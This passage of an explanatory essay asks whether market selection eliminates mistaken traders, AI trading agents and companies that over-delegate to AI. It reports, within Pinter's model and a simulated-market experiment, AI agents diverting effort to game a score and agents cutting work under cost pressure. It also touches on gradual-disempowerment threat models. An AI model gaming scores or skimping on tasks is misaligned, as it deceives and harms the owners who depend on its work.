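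Brazilian day traders seem to have used the wrong information when deciding whether to quit. According to a summary by LeCompte, who reviews investment research, a 2023 paper by Chague, Giovannetti and two co-authors found that the decisions of 39,744 day traders to quit were related to whether they had made or lost money on their last day and how often they had won in the past, but not to the size of their losses or their overall profit. A single day's result is almost no evidence of skill, and someone who makes many small gains and a few large losses can win on most days and still lose money overall.

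### A laboratory test of biased beliefs

Account records rarely show what traders believe or how much of their wealth they spend, and both matter for market selection. In the calibrated economies, mistaken traders could survive by saving more than accurate ones, but the models did not show whether they would.

Kendall and Oprea tested this experimentally in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?* (2018). Subjects divided their wealth between consumption and two securities, whose values depended on the answer to a hard reasoning task based on the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the others to show that it is empty. The contestant can then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people think the odds are even.

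Most subjects in the main version of the experiment formed badly biased beliefs and consumed too much. The minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the best possible amount. Biased subjects therefore had two disadvantages, since they invested less of their wealth and had worse beliefs about what to invest in. Kendall and Oprea conclude that this strongly supports the market selection hypothesis.

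The coin market from the first section shows how much saving matters. Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility thinks the odds are even when they are two to one. If this trader and an accurate one reinvest the same share of their wealth, the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's halves about every 12 bets. If the accurate trader reinvests 90 per cent each time, the mistaken one could keep up by reinvesting a little over 95 per cent. If the mistaken trader reinvests only 85 per cent, their relative wealth halves about every six bets.

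The experiment tests one kind of reasoning error, and people who misjudge a probability puzzle may not be the ones who overspend in everyday life. Overspending also matters less for a day trader with a salary, who can spend everything left in the account and start again next month.

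## Learning algorithms and AI agents that trade

Most of the traders discussed so far either never learn or, like many day traders in Taiwan, learn too slowly. A trading algorithm can revise its forecasts after every bet, but it can still be eliminated if a rival learns faster, because it never catches up after the losses it makes while learning. Since 2025, people have also given AI models real money to trade. Most of these accounts have lost money, some within weeks, but developers often replace a model long before the market could eliminate it.

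### Regret and relative wealth

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos study competition between learners in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. Their market works like the coin market in the first section, and they compare traders by regret, a standard measure in computer science. A trader's regret is the log wealth they would have had by sticking to the single best division of money, chosen with hindsight, minus the log wealth they actually have.

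Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 times in 100 tosses. With hindsight, the best fixed choice was to put 60 per cent of the money on heads. A trader who always put 55 per cent on heads has a regret of 0.51, and one who always put 50 per cent has a regret of 2.01. The hindsight benchmark is the same for both, so it drops out of the comparison. If traders A and B started level,

ln(A's wealth / B's wealth) = B's regret − A's regret

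Here the difference is 1.50, so the trader who put 55 per cent on heads has e^1.50, or 4.5, times as much money as the other. The equation holds after any number of bets and for any method of choosing them.

Even a trader who knows a coin's true odds has an average regret of about 0.5, however long the game lasts, because results rarely match those odds exactly. If a trader holds a fixed mistaken belief, regret grows in proportion to the number of bets, which gives the constant growth gap described in earlier sections.

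### How a good learner can vanish

Computer scientists call an algorithm "no-regret" if its regret per bet tends to zero. One such algorithm for betting on coin tosses starts by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely, then updates by Bayes' rule. Its total regret keeps growing, but only as half the logarithm of the number of bets. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, then after 100 tosses the algorithm typically has about 14 per cent as much wealth as a trader who knew this from the start. That falls to about 1.4 per cent after 10,000 tosses and 0.14 per cent after a million.

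Now suppose its rival is a Bayesian who considers only three possibilities, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and initially thinks them equally likely. The Bayesian always has as much wealth as if they had split their starting money equally among three traders, each of whom held one of those beliefs and never changed it. One of the three is right, so the Bayesian always has at least a third of what a fully informed trader would have. The no-regret algorithm has no such guaranteed minimum, and its wealth relative to the Bayesian's tends to zero.

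The algorithm has learned very well by the usual standard, since its growth over a million tosses falls short of the informed trader's by less than 0.001 per cent per toss. But its total shortfall grows without limit, while the Bayesian's does not. Selection between the two keeps slowing, as it did for the traders in the first section who had an extra parameter to learn.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos also simulated these contests. A Bayesian whose three hypotheses included the true one drove out a no-regret learner that chose from the same three. Two Bayesians, one with three hypotheses and the other with four, coexisted when both lists included the true one. If each starts by giving all its hypotheses equal probability, the Bayesian with three should end up with about 57 per cent of the wealth, because it loses less while ruling out the false ones.

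### How a Bayesian can fail

The Bayesian's advantage depends on having the true probability among the hypotheses considered. Otherwise, the Bayesian settles on the closest wrong hypothesis and falls behind at a constant rate, so any no-regret learner eventually wins. In another simulation, the true chance was again 0.7, but the Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The rival algorithm could choose 0.7, 0.9 or 0.3, and kept trying the wrong ones for a while. The Bayesian still held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 bets, but in the second half of the million-bet simulation, the rival held nearly all of it almost all the time.

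A slightly wrong Bayesian stays ahead longer against a rival with higher regret. Suppose the coin is fair and the Bayesian's best hypothesis puts the probability of heads at 0.6. The Bayesian typically stays ahead for about 280 bets if the rival's regret is the logarithm of the number of bets, and for about 2,500 if it is the square root. If the best hypothesis is 0.55, the figures are about 1,460 and 40,000.

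Small errors in updating can also ruin a trader. Suppose a Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the truth, but they randomly give each new result 10 per cent too much or too little weight compared with everything seen before. The errors average zero, but each multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.9 or 1.1, and one of each multiplies it by 0.99. Old evidence therefore typically loses half its weight every 138 bets, by the same arithmetic that halved the optimist's relative wealth in the first section. The Bayesian never settles on the truth because they keep changing their mind in response to recent luck.

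A change in the true probability can do even more damage. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 for 1,000 tosses and then drops to 0.3, and a Bayesian considers only these two possibilities. The Bayesian has become so sure of 0.7 that it takes about another 1,000 tosses before 0.3 seems equally likely. During those tosses, their wealth relative to someone who knew about the change halves about every two tosses.

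Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos propose a simple remedy. After each update, the Bayesian trader adds 1/n² to the probability of every hypothesis, where n is the number of bets so far. After 1,000 tosses, this keeps the probability of the 0.3 hypothesis at about one in a million, and the trader needs only about 40 tosses to change their mind. In case the true probability isn't among the hypotheses, they also suggest running a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian one and switching to it permanently if the Bayesian one falls too far behind it.

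All these times are in bets, so a firm that makes thousands of independent bets a day could go through them in days.

### AI models with 10,000 dollars each

The best-known test of AI traders with real money is Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the startup Nof1 between large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the contest that Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes, six models each got 10,000 dollars and the same instructions and price data, but no news. Every two or three minutes, each model could trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow a coin's price, never expire, and make it easy to take positions much larger than the account.

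The contest began on 18 October 2025, lasted 17 days and allowed leverage of up to 20 times. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* agree on which two models made money but give different losses for the other four, perhaps because their figures come from different times.

| Model | Return according to Sina | Return according to ForkLog |
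|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

One of Claude's trades shows how accounts could change so fast. On the second day, with 10,259 dollars in its account and a position in another coin already open, Claude bought about 67,000 dollars' worth of bitcoin, bringing its total positions to nearly eight times the value of its account. It planned to sell if bitcoin fell by 1.5 per cent, which would have cost it a tenth of the account. Bitcoin rose by 2.8 per cent in under 16 hours, and Claude made about 1,840 dollars before fees, or 18 per cent of the account. Two weeks later, the account was worth far less than at the start.

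Luck alone could produce results like those in the table. Suppose a trader with no skill keeps positions worth five times the account in coins with a volatility of 50 per cent a year. By the growth formula, the account typically halves in less than three months, even if the coins' average return is zero and trading is free. After 17 days, about a quarter of such traders would have gained at least as much as Qwen, and about 6 per cent would have lost at least 63 per cent. In a group of six, the chance that at least one would lose that much is about 31 per cent.

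The contest therefore shows that high leverage can destroy most of an account within weeks, but it provides very little evidence about which model trades best. The detection-time formula implies that a model would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9, twice the median for the high-frequency firms described earlier, to be two standard deviations above zero in 17 days. Nof1 itself warned that the test was short and the samples were small.

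The next round began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology stocks in four contests with different rules, each with 10,000 dollars per contest. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money and only 6 made a profit.

The ranking changed too. The best performer was Grok 4.20, a newer version of a model that had lost about half its money in the first round. It gained 12 per cent over all four contests and 35 per cent in the one where models could see how their rivals were doing. In that contest Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418, though Qwen had won the first round with only 43. Both the market and some of the models had changed, so the two rounds are not repeated measurements of the same traders. According to Sina, Nof1 had not started the second season by late November 2026.

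Other contests have had similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 of them. ThinkAdvisor reports that every one had at least one profitable model, which luck would almost guarantee, but that the median model made money in only two. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day test on stocks and prediction markets, found that models that did well in one market did not reliably do well in the other. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports better results. Some of its AI traders made money and often beat holding the asset, although no model was consistently best.

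### Thousands of accounts

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on a much larger group in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their own laboratory built the trading platforms. In February and March 2026, 3,505 users funded AI agents that traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model. The median account kept 49 per cent of its money, and 16 per cent of accounts made a profit.

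Yet users together withdrew 92 per cent of the money they had deposited, so some accounts, probably including large ones, did far better than the median. Agents could also lose money without forecasting badly, because each trade cost 2.3 per cent. An agent that traded its whole account 30 times would lose half of it in fees.

From June to August, Barton and colleagues followed a second group of agents, most of which traded with imaginary money at real prices. These agents ignored volatility when they chose their leverage. Their median leverage was 5 for both the calmest and the most volatile coins, although the latter were 5.7 times as volatile. At the same leverage, that difference makes the compounding penalty in the growth formula about 32 times as large. The exchange's rules forced the agents out of 0.7 per cent of positions in the calmest group and 4.3 per cent in the most volatile.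 These forced exits accounted for 205 of the 6,400 positions and 74 per cent of gross losses.

Much of the danger came from settings users had chosen. Trend-following agents set to trade as often as possible held 11 per cent of the positions but suffered 62 per cent of the forced closures. Barton and colleagues gave leading models 416 recorded situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions. Losses in these accounts therefore probably select among users and their settings more than among models.

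### Replacement before elimination

Forecasting contests show more clearly how fast AI models themselves are changing. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' average lead per question in each round.

| Round | Professionals' lead, points per question |
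|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from zero. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using a separate test.

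These scores translate roughly into growth gaps, because Metaculus also uses logarithms. On a yes-or-no question, a team's lead is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the other team's. A lead of 20 points is therefore a growth gap of 0.20 per question. If both teams had bet their beliefs against each other, the bots' relative wealth would have halved every three or four questions in the second quarter of 2025. At the summer 2026 gap, which may not be real, halving would take about 270 questions.

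The bots improved this much without anyone having to lose money, because their makers installed newer models and wrote better software around them. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which have used nearly the same instructions since 2024 but run on different models. According to Metaculus, one using OpenAI's o1 won the bot contest in early 2025, and one using the newer o3 came second a few months later. By spring 2026, none of Metaculus's bots made the top ten, and the best of them ran on GPT-5.1.

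Replacing a trading model differs from eliminating a trader because the owner keeps the money and changes the beliefs. Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility has a belief error of 0.1 and competes with an accurate one. If the trader keeps the same model, its relative wealth halves every 139 years. If it installs a new model each year with an error 10 per cent smaller than the last, its relative wealth never falls by more than about 2.6 per cent in a typical history. This fits Majumdar's result that a trader survives if the sum of its squared errors over time is finite. But replacement comes too late to prevent heavy losses if the first error is very large. With an initial error of 1, the same yearly improvements would leave the trader with only about 7 per cent of its original relative wealth.

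A model that forecasts better does not necessarily trade profitably. Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, told Bloomberg (in an article republished by ThinkAdvisor) that language models are good at research but tend to mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often. A model that forecasts as well as professionals would also struggle to profit, because professionals have already set the prices.

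*How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (Barucca and Morone, 2025) distinguishes traders who can work out the true probabilities and the best strategy from those who cannot. AI lowers the cost of joining the first group, so predictable patterns should disappear sooner and leave less profit for everyone else. Barucca and Morone also expect prices to become harder to model as traders improve, which would force traders to keep upgrading to keep up. Their argument is theoretical and gives no timescale. If only some traders upgrade, the gap in wealth growth between them and the others should widen, but if everyone adopts equally good models, it should shrink and selection should slow down.

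### AI traders that make the same mistakes

Selection also needs traders who disagree. If everyone in the coin market believes that a fair coin has a 0.55 chance of heads, the price is 0.55 and no wealth moves, even though everyone is wrong. Real markets could come closer to this if many traders use the same few AI models.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises evidence that different models make similar errors. In one study of a prediction market, ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.68 between any two forecasters, if every pair was equally correlated. In another study, AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and the more capable models behaved more alike.

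The agents that Barton and colleagues followed in early 2026 also often bought or sold at about the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. Over the three weeks, there were 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, and the agents' portfolios became more alike. The agents all used the same model, so these results do not show how similar the behavior of different models is. In Alpha Arena, models with identical instructions traded quite differently. For example, Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok and Gemini often did.

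Similar behaviour can also make prices more accurate if the models are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced noise traders. Prices stayed closer to fundamental value as the models' share rose, because the models traded against mispricing. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 models in simulated markets and found much more varied behaviour, with some agents' profitable trading making prices more volatile.

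*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models a market in which AI agents manage money for ordinary investors. In the model, spreading the investors across more AI providers did not reduce market-wide forced selling, but making the agents' automatic rules less synchronised did. A highly leveraged trader with accurate forecasts could be ruined in such a sell-off along with traders whose forecasts were wrong.

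## Could selection act within the few years of a fast AI transition?

Companies now give AI agents whole jobs as well as trades, including software work, purchasing and some decisions that managers used to make. A company that delegates too much could suffer a disaster, for example if an agent wrecks its records or commits it to contracts it can't honour. One hope is that markets would eliminate such companies, as they are supposed to eliminate bad traders. For this to happen, companies that delegate too much must have more disasters than careful ones, and must lose more growth from those disasters than they gain from delegating. Markets must also eliminate them before they dominate the economy, because after that their failures would hurt everyone.

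### Does competition reward delegation?

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will push companies to delegate more and more to AI. At first, people will check an AI system's work carefully. As months or years go by without a serious error, they will drop the checks to save money, then give the system vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist will lose out to those that delegate.

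Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden jump in what AI can do. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can't compete at all. Investors have reason to prefer companies that rely on AI, because a company can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar pressure on AI developers, who risk losing customers to less cautious rivals if they delay a model for more testing.

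Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. Uber, whose self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this difference in success to safety.

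Four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the case of the fourth, Tesla, undecided. A regulator also contributed to the outcome by revoking Cruise's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition made steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants more dangerous until governments intervened, because owners could push the costs of accidents onto other people. Customers can usually tell which company's car crashed, but they find it much harder to trace harm from a social media feed, and social media companies have had less reason to be careful. The hope that competition will favour careful companies is therefore more plausible for AI whose failures are obvious and easy to trace.

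People could also stop excessive delegation through politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that nobody challenges the AI systems. Public resistance might work faster than market selection, but it would not depend on reckless companies losing money.

### How many years selection would have

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. AI would then speed up its own development enough to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His argument relies heavily on mathematics, where AI went from failing most high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

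In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will set off an explosion of progress within three years. Erdil doubts that better software alone, running on a fixed supply of chips, would keep speeding up research for long. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance of an explosion in the next few years above 50 per cent.

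These forecasts leave between one and 14 years from the end of 2026. They describe what AI will be able to do, and companies may take longer to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for tasks with serious consequences, even where no regulation prevented it. But Patel cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

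### The growth gap needed

To shrink one group's relative size by a factor R within T years takes a growth gap of

ln(R) / T

For a trader's wealth to halve relative to a well-calibrated trader's in three years, their growth rates must differ by 0.693/3, or 0.23 a year. For it to fall to a tenth in five years, the difference must be 2.303/5, or 0.46 a year. A trader with logarithmic utility who bets on a single stock with 15 per cent volatility would have to misjudge its average return by about 10 percentage points a year to fall behind at the first rate, and by about 14 points at the second.

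The table shows how much relative wealth the losing group would keep at the rates found in earlier sections. The last column covers the time until Erdil's median date.

| Losing group | Growth gap per year | Relative wealth left after 5 years | Left after 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who overestimate the economy's growth by half a point | 0.004 | 98% | 95% |
| Investors who overreact to a worthless signal | 0.022 | 89% | 73% |
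| Stock traders with a leverage of 4 | 0.054 | 76% | 47% |
| Investors who misjudge many assets by 20 per cent | 0.12 | 55% | 19% |
| Taiwanese day traders who trade their whole account daily | 0.60 | 5% | under 0.1% |

Only the day traders lose wealth fast enough for selection to act within a five-year transition, because they take losses from their mistakes on about 250 days a year. Even the investors who misjudge many assets would have more than half of their relative wealth left after five years. Companies that delegate too much would have to fail very often, or lose a great deal of money when they fail, to shrink as fast as a day trader's account.

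### Faster growth against a risk of ruin

In the calculation above, the mistaken group has no advantage to offset its losses. Companies delegate to AI because they expect to gain from it, so a more realistic example would include both a benefit and a risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies that delegate heavily grow 20 percentage points a year faster than careful ones, measured in log size, but have a ruin hazard of 5 per cent a year. If the companies fail independently, 78 per cent of them survive five years. Each survivor has grown 2.7-fold relative to a careful company, so the group's expected relative size is 2.1 times what it was. If the two groups started with half the market each, the delegating companies now have about 68 per cent of it, despite the failures.

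Failures outweigh the delegating group's faster growth only when the hazard exceeds 20 per cent a year, and just above that level the group's relative size falls very slowly. Halving it in three years would require a hazard of about 43 per cent, with roughly a third of these companies failing every year. Cutting it to a tenth in five years would require a hazard of about 66 per cent, with nearly half failing every year.

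Frequent smaller disasters could also cancel a 20-point advantage. To do so, disasters that each destroy a tenth of a company would have to hit every delegating company about twice a year. Companies would learn sooner from these losses than from rare catastrophes. But if agents make few small errors and occasional enormous ones, companies would learn little about the danger from the small ones.

New investment would further raise the hazard needed for selection to act, just as refilling their accounts kept day traders in the market despite their losses. If investors replaced half of what the failures destroyed with new companies that delegated just as heavily, the hazard would have to exceed 40 per cent instead of 20. Investors might well do this because the surviving companies would have the best growth records in the market.

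### When they all fail together

Suppose that all the delegating companies rely on the same AI model, and a single flaw would ruin them all at once. If the yearly hazard is still 5 per cent, there is a 22 per cent chance that they all fail within five years. Otherwise none of them fails, and their share of the market rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

If the companies fail together, the group's expected relative size is the same as when they failed one by one, but there are no earlier failures to warn observers. Suppose the true hazard were 20 per cent a year, high enough to cancel the growth advantage. If companies failed independently, an observer who watched 15 of them for a year would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If they could only fail together, the observer would have to watch for 15 years to have the same chance. Shared failures are a serious possibility because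 researchers have found similar errors in different AI models, as the previous section described.

The failure must also come before these companies dominate. If domination means 90 per cent of the market, then starting from half, their relative size has to grow ninefold, which takes 11 years at 20 points a year. The chance that the shared failure comes first is 42 per cent. In general, if h is the hazard and g the growth advantage, the chance that the failure comes before relative size has grown by a factor R is

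1 − R^(−h/g)

The chance that a failure occurs before the delegating companies dominate depends only on the ratio of the hazard to the growth advantage. If AI made growth and failures happen ten times as fast, these companies would dominate in 13 months instead of 11 years, and the chance of a failure before then would still be 42 per cent. The faster pace therefore wouldn't make selection more likely to favour careful companies, and might make it less likely, because courts, regulators and insurers would probably not speed up as much.

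A failure large enough to ruin half the market would also damage careful companies. In the extreme case, it hurts every company equally, so market shares don't change. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy with this kind of loss. Each company gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent's objective includes both the company's profit and a score that the owner doesn't value, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent therefore diverts some capacity to raising the score. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the chance of a disaster that destroys the same fraction of everyone's income.

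In Pinter's model, price changes limit how much capacity agents divert, even if no company fails. When agents divert capacity, companies have less use for workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the agents' remaining useful work more profitable, which draws some capacity back. Prices could do this much faster than bankruptcies could, but the risk of a shared disaster weakens the effect. For example, a 22 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys half of all output lowers the expected reward for useful work by 11 per cent, while the reward for a high score stays the same. Diversion can therefore lead to more diversion, and the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of it.

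Pinter asked leading AI systems to suggest realistic values for the model, and their central answers implied fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. The agents must also care about profit for prices to affect them, which assumes that companies have aligned them well enough.

### When arriving first is what pays

In the examples above, delegating companies gain a little each year. If most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, only a much higher risk will deter them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between pairs of AI developers. Unsafe developers skip precautions and work faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out all their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever does better.

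Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the final prize is worth far more than anything earned on the way. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones share it sooner, but may lose it in a setback. Developers do better if they are all safe than if they are all unsafe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent. But an unsafe developer who faces a safe one wins the whole prize unless there is a setback, so being unsafe is more tempting. If developers copy their more successful rivals, safety is favoured only when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers become unsafe even though they would all do better if they were all safe.

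In long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, safe developers take over at much lower levels of risk. A fast transition is closer to the short race. It leaves less time for disasters to happen and makes ignoring them more tempting. Han and colleagues find that this also holds when setbacks hurt both developers.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies when two profit-maximising companies would slow AI development without government intervention. Each company chooses its speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by slowing down alone, even if safety research moves almost as fast as the companies do. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that dividing an industry's resources among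 more companies shifts them towards speed.

People also respond to rivals more than these models' focus on risk suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants for a game in which unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money but increased the risk of a setback. Each group faced a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 60 per cent as when it was 90. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

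The results about opponents and falling behind come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned, and a game for small stakes is very different from running a company. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that careful companies would stay careful while waiting for their rivals to fail.

### Copying can outrun selection

Companies can also start or stop delegating without anyone going bankrupt. The table uses the earlier example of independent failures and a 20-point growth advantage to show the delegating companies' market share after five years if they start with half. The switching rate is the share of a group's total size that moves to the other group each year.

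| | Ruin hazard 5% a year | Ruin hazard 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 68% | 44% |
| 10% of careful companies a year start to delegate | 82% | 65% |
| 10% of delegating companies a year become careful | 45% | 26% |

At a hazard of 25 per cent, selection works against delegation, but a modest flow of imitators still raises the market share of companies that delegate from 50 to 65 per cent. At a hazard of 5 per cent, selection favours delegation, but that share falls if enough companies are frightened into giving it up. Over a few years, imitation can affect market share more than company failures do. Early in a transition, the fastest-growing companies are likely to be those that delegate heavily and have not yet had a disaster, so most imitators may copy heavy delegation even when selection works against it.

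Hendrycks argues that AI could evolve very fast because many generations could pass in minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also notes that developers can retrain, rewrite and recombine AI agents without the limits that slow biological evolution.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twenty AI agents, all running on the same Claude model but with different written instructions. The agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions adapted from one of the five most profitable agents.

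In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent that got every question wrong went bankrupt after three rounds. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent, although fewer than 20 agents were replaced in a typical run. Some of this improvement may have come from the rewriting itself, because accuracy also rose to 67 per cent in a version with no payments or bankruptcies, though that rise was not statistically significant.

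In another version, the market charged agents for every token, or piece of text, they produced, but did not penalise wrong answers. The agents soon wrote much less and stopped working through the problems properly, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Nobody had told them how the market paid them. Their behaviour changed because selection favoured short answers, which were usually wrong.

The experiment shows that selection can be fast when mistakes are frequent, each mistake is expensive and copies of the winners quickly replace the losers. It also shows that selection can increase a danger just as fast if the market doesn't penalize it. If customers pay for cheap, quick work and can't see how safe it is, selection among AI agents may make them less safe. Copying agents quickly doesn't make rare disasters easier to learn about. A million copies of one agent provide a lot of evidence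 about its everyday errors, but if they would all fail in the same unusual situation, nobody learns about that failure until the situation arises.

### Making companies pay before the disaster

Liability law and insurance could help by turning a rare future loss into a regular cost. The International AI Safety Report notes that much of the potential harm from AI falls on people outside the company responsible. Suppose each disaster in the earlier example ruins the company and also causes outsiders damage worth three times the company's size. With a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year, an insurer would have to charge at least 15 per cent of the company's size annually to cover that damage. Together with the 5 per cent expected loss from ruin, this premium would cancel the 20-point growth advantage long before most of the companies had failed.

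The right to sue would achieve much less without compulsory insurance, since a ruined company can't pay for damage that exceeds its own worth three times over. Lenders face the same problem with a bankrupt trader. Insurers would also have to estimate the hazard from very little history. If they copied the hedge funds' lenders and cut their prices after a few quiet years, premiums would be lowest when companies had delegated the most. A shared failure would bring all the claims at once, so insurers might refuse to cover it.

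Narayanan and Kapoor say that dangerous races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. They see inspections, audits and labels as alternatives to liability. But in Pinter's model, if all companies spend more on checking their agents, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off, but no company has enough reason to make that shift alone.

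### Where companies differ from traders

In the coin market, every dollar a mistaken trader loses goes to someone with a better forecast. When an AI agent ruins a company, much of the value disappears instead. Careful rivals gain only if customers move to them, and they may lose business too if frightened customers avoid the whole industry.

A trader's wealth also changes automatically with each result, while a company's growth depends on managers, customers and investors. Better companies do not grow much faster than worse ones. Dosi, Moschella and Tamagni found only a weak link between manufacturers' productivity and their growth, and concluded that companies improve mostly by learning, with selection playing a smaller part (*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth across US and Europe*). Secchi and co-authors (2010) found that efficient companies in Italy and France stayed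 more profitable but grew little or no faster (*Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*). Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) found that more productive new American companies were more likely to survive, but that differences in productivity explained only a modest part of failures (*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*).

If productivity has as little effect on growth as these studies find, a 20-point advantage from delegating is probably too high for most industries, and careful companies may have more time than Hendrycks or Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But any correction would also be slower. With an advantage of 5 points and a hazard of 10 per cent, selection would favour the careful companies, yet after five years the delegating group would still have 78 per cent of its original relative size. The studies also describe economies in which people did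 most of the work, so growth rates could differ much more once companies can copy their workers.

Maximising profit can also make a company less likely to survive. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models entrepreneurs who raise money by promising investors dividends from uncertain earnings. An entrepreneur who maximises the expected discounted value of those dividends is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while many others have a chance of surviving forever. After a long enough time, practically all the surviving companies are ones that did not maximise profits. But this result concerns the distant future and doesn't specify how quickly profit maximisers fail, so it is little encouragement to companies that give up some profit for safety. Investors also have good reason to fund profit maximisers for as long as they last.

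The size of a failing company also matters. A small trader who loses everything barely affects the rest of the market. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a large enough company with a poor attitude to accidents "might take down civilization with it" before going out of business. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents, and would rather prevent it than rely on the company's eventual bankruptcy.
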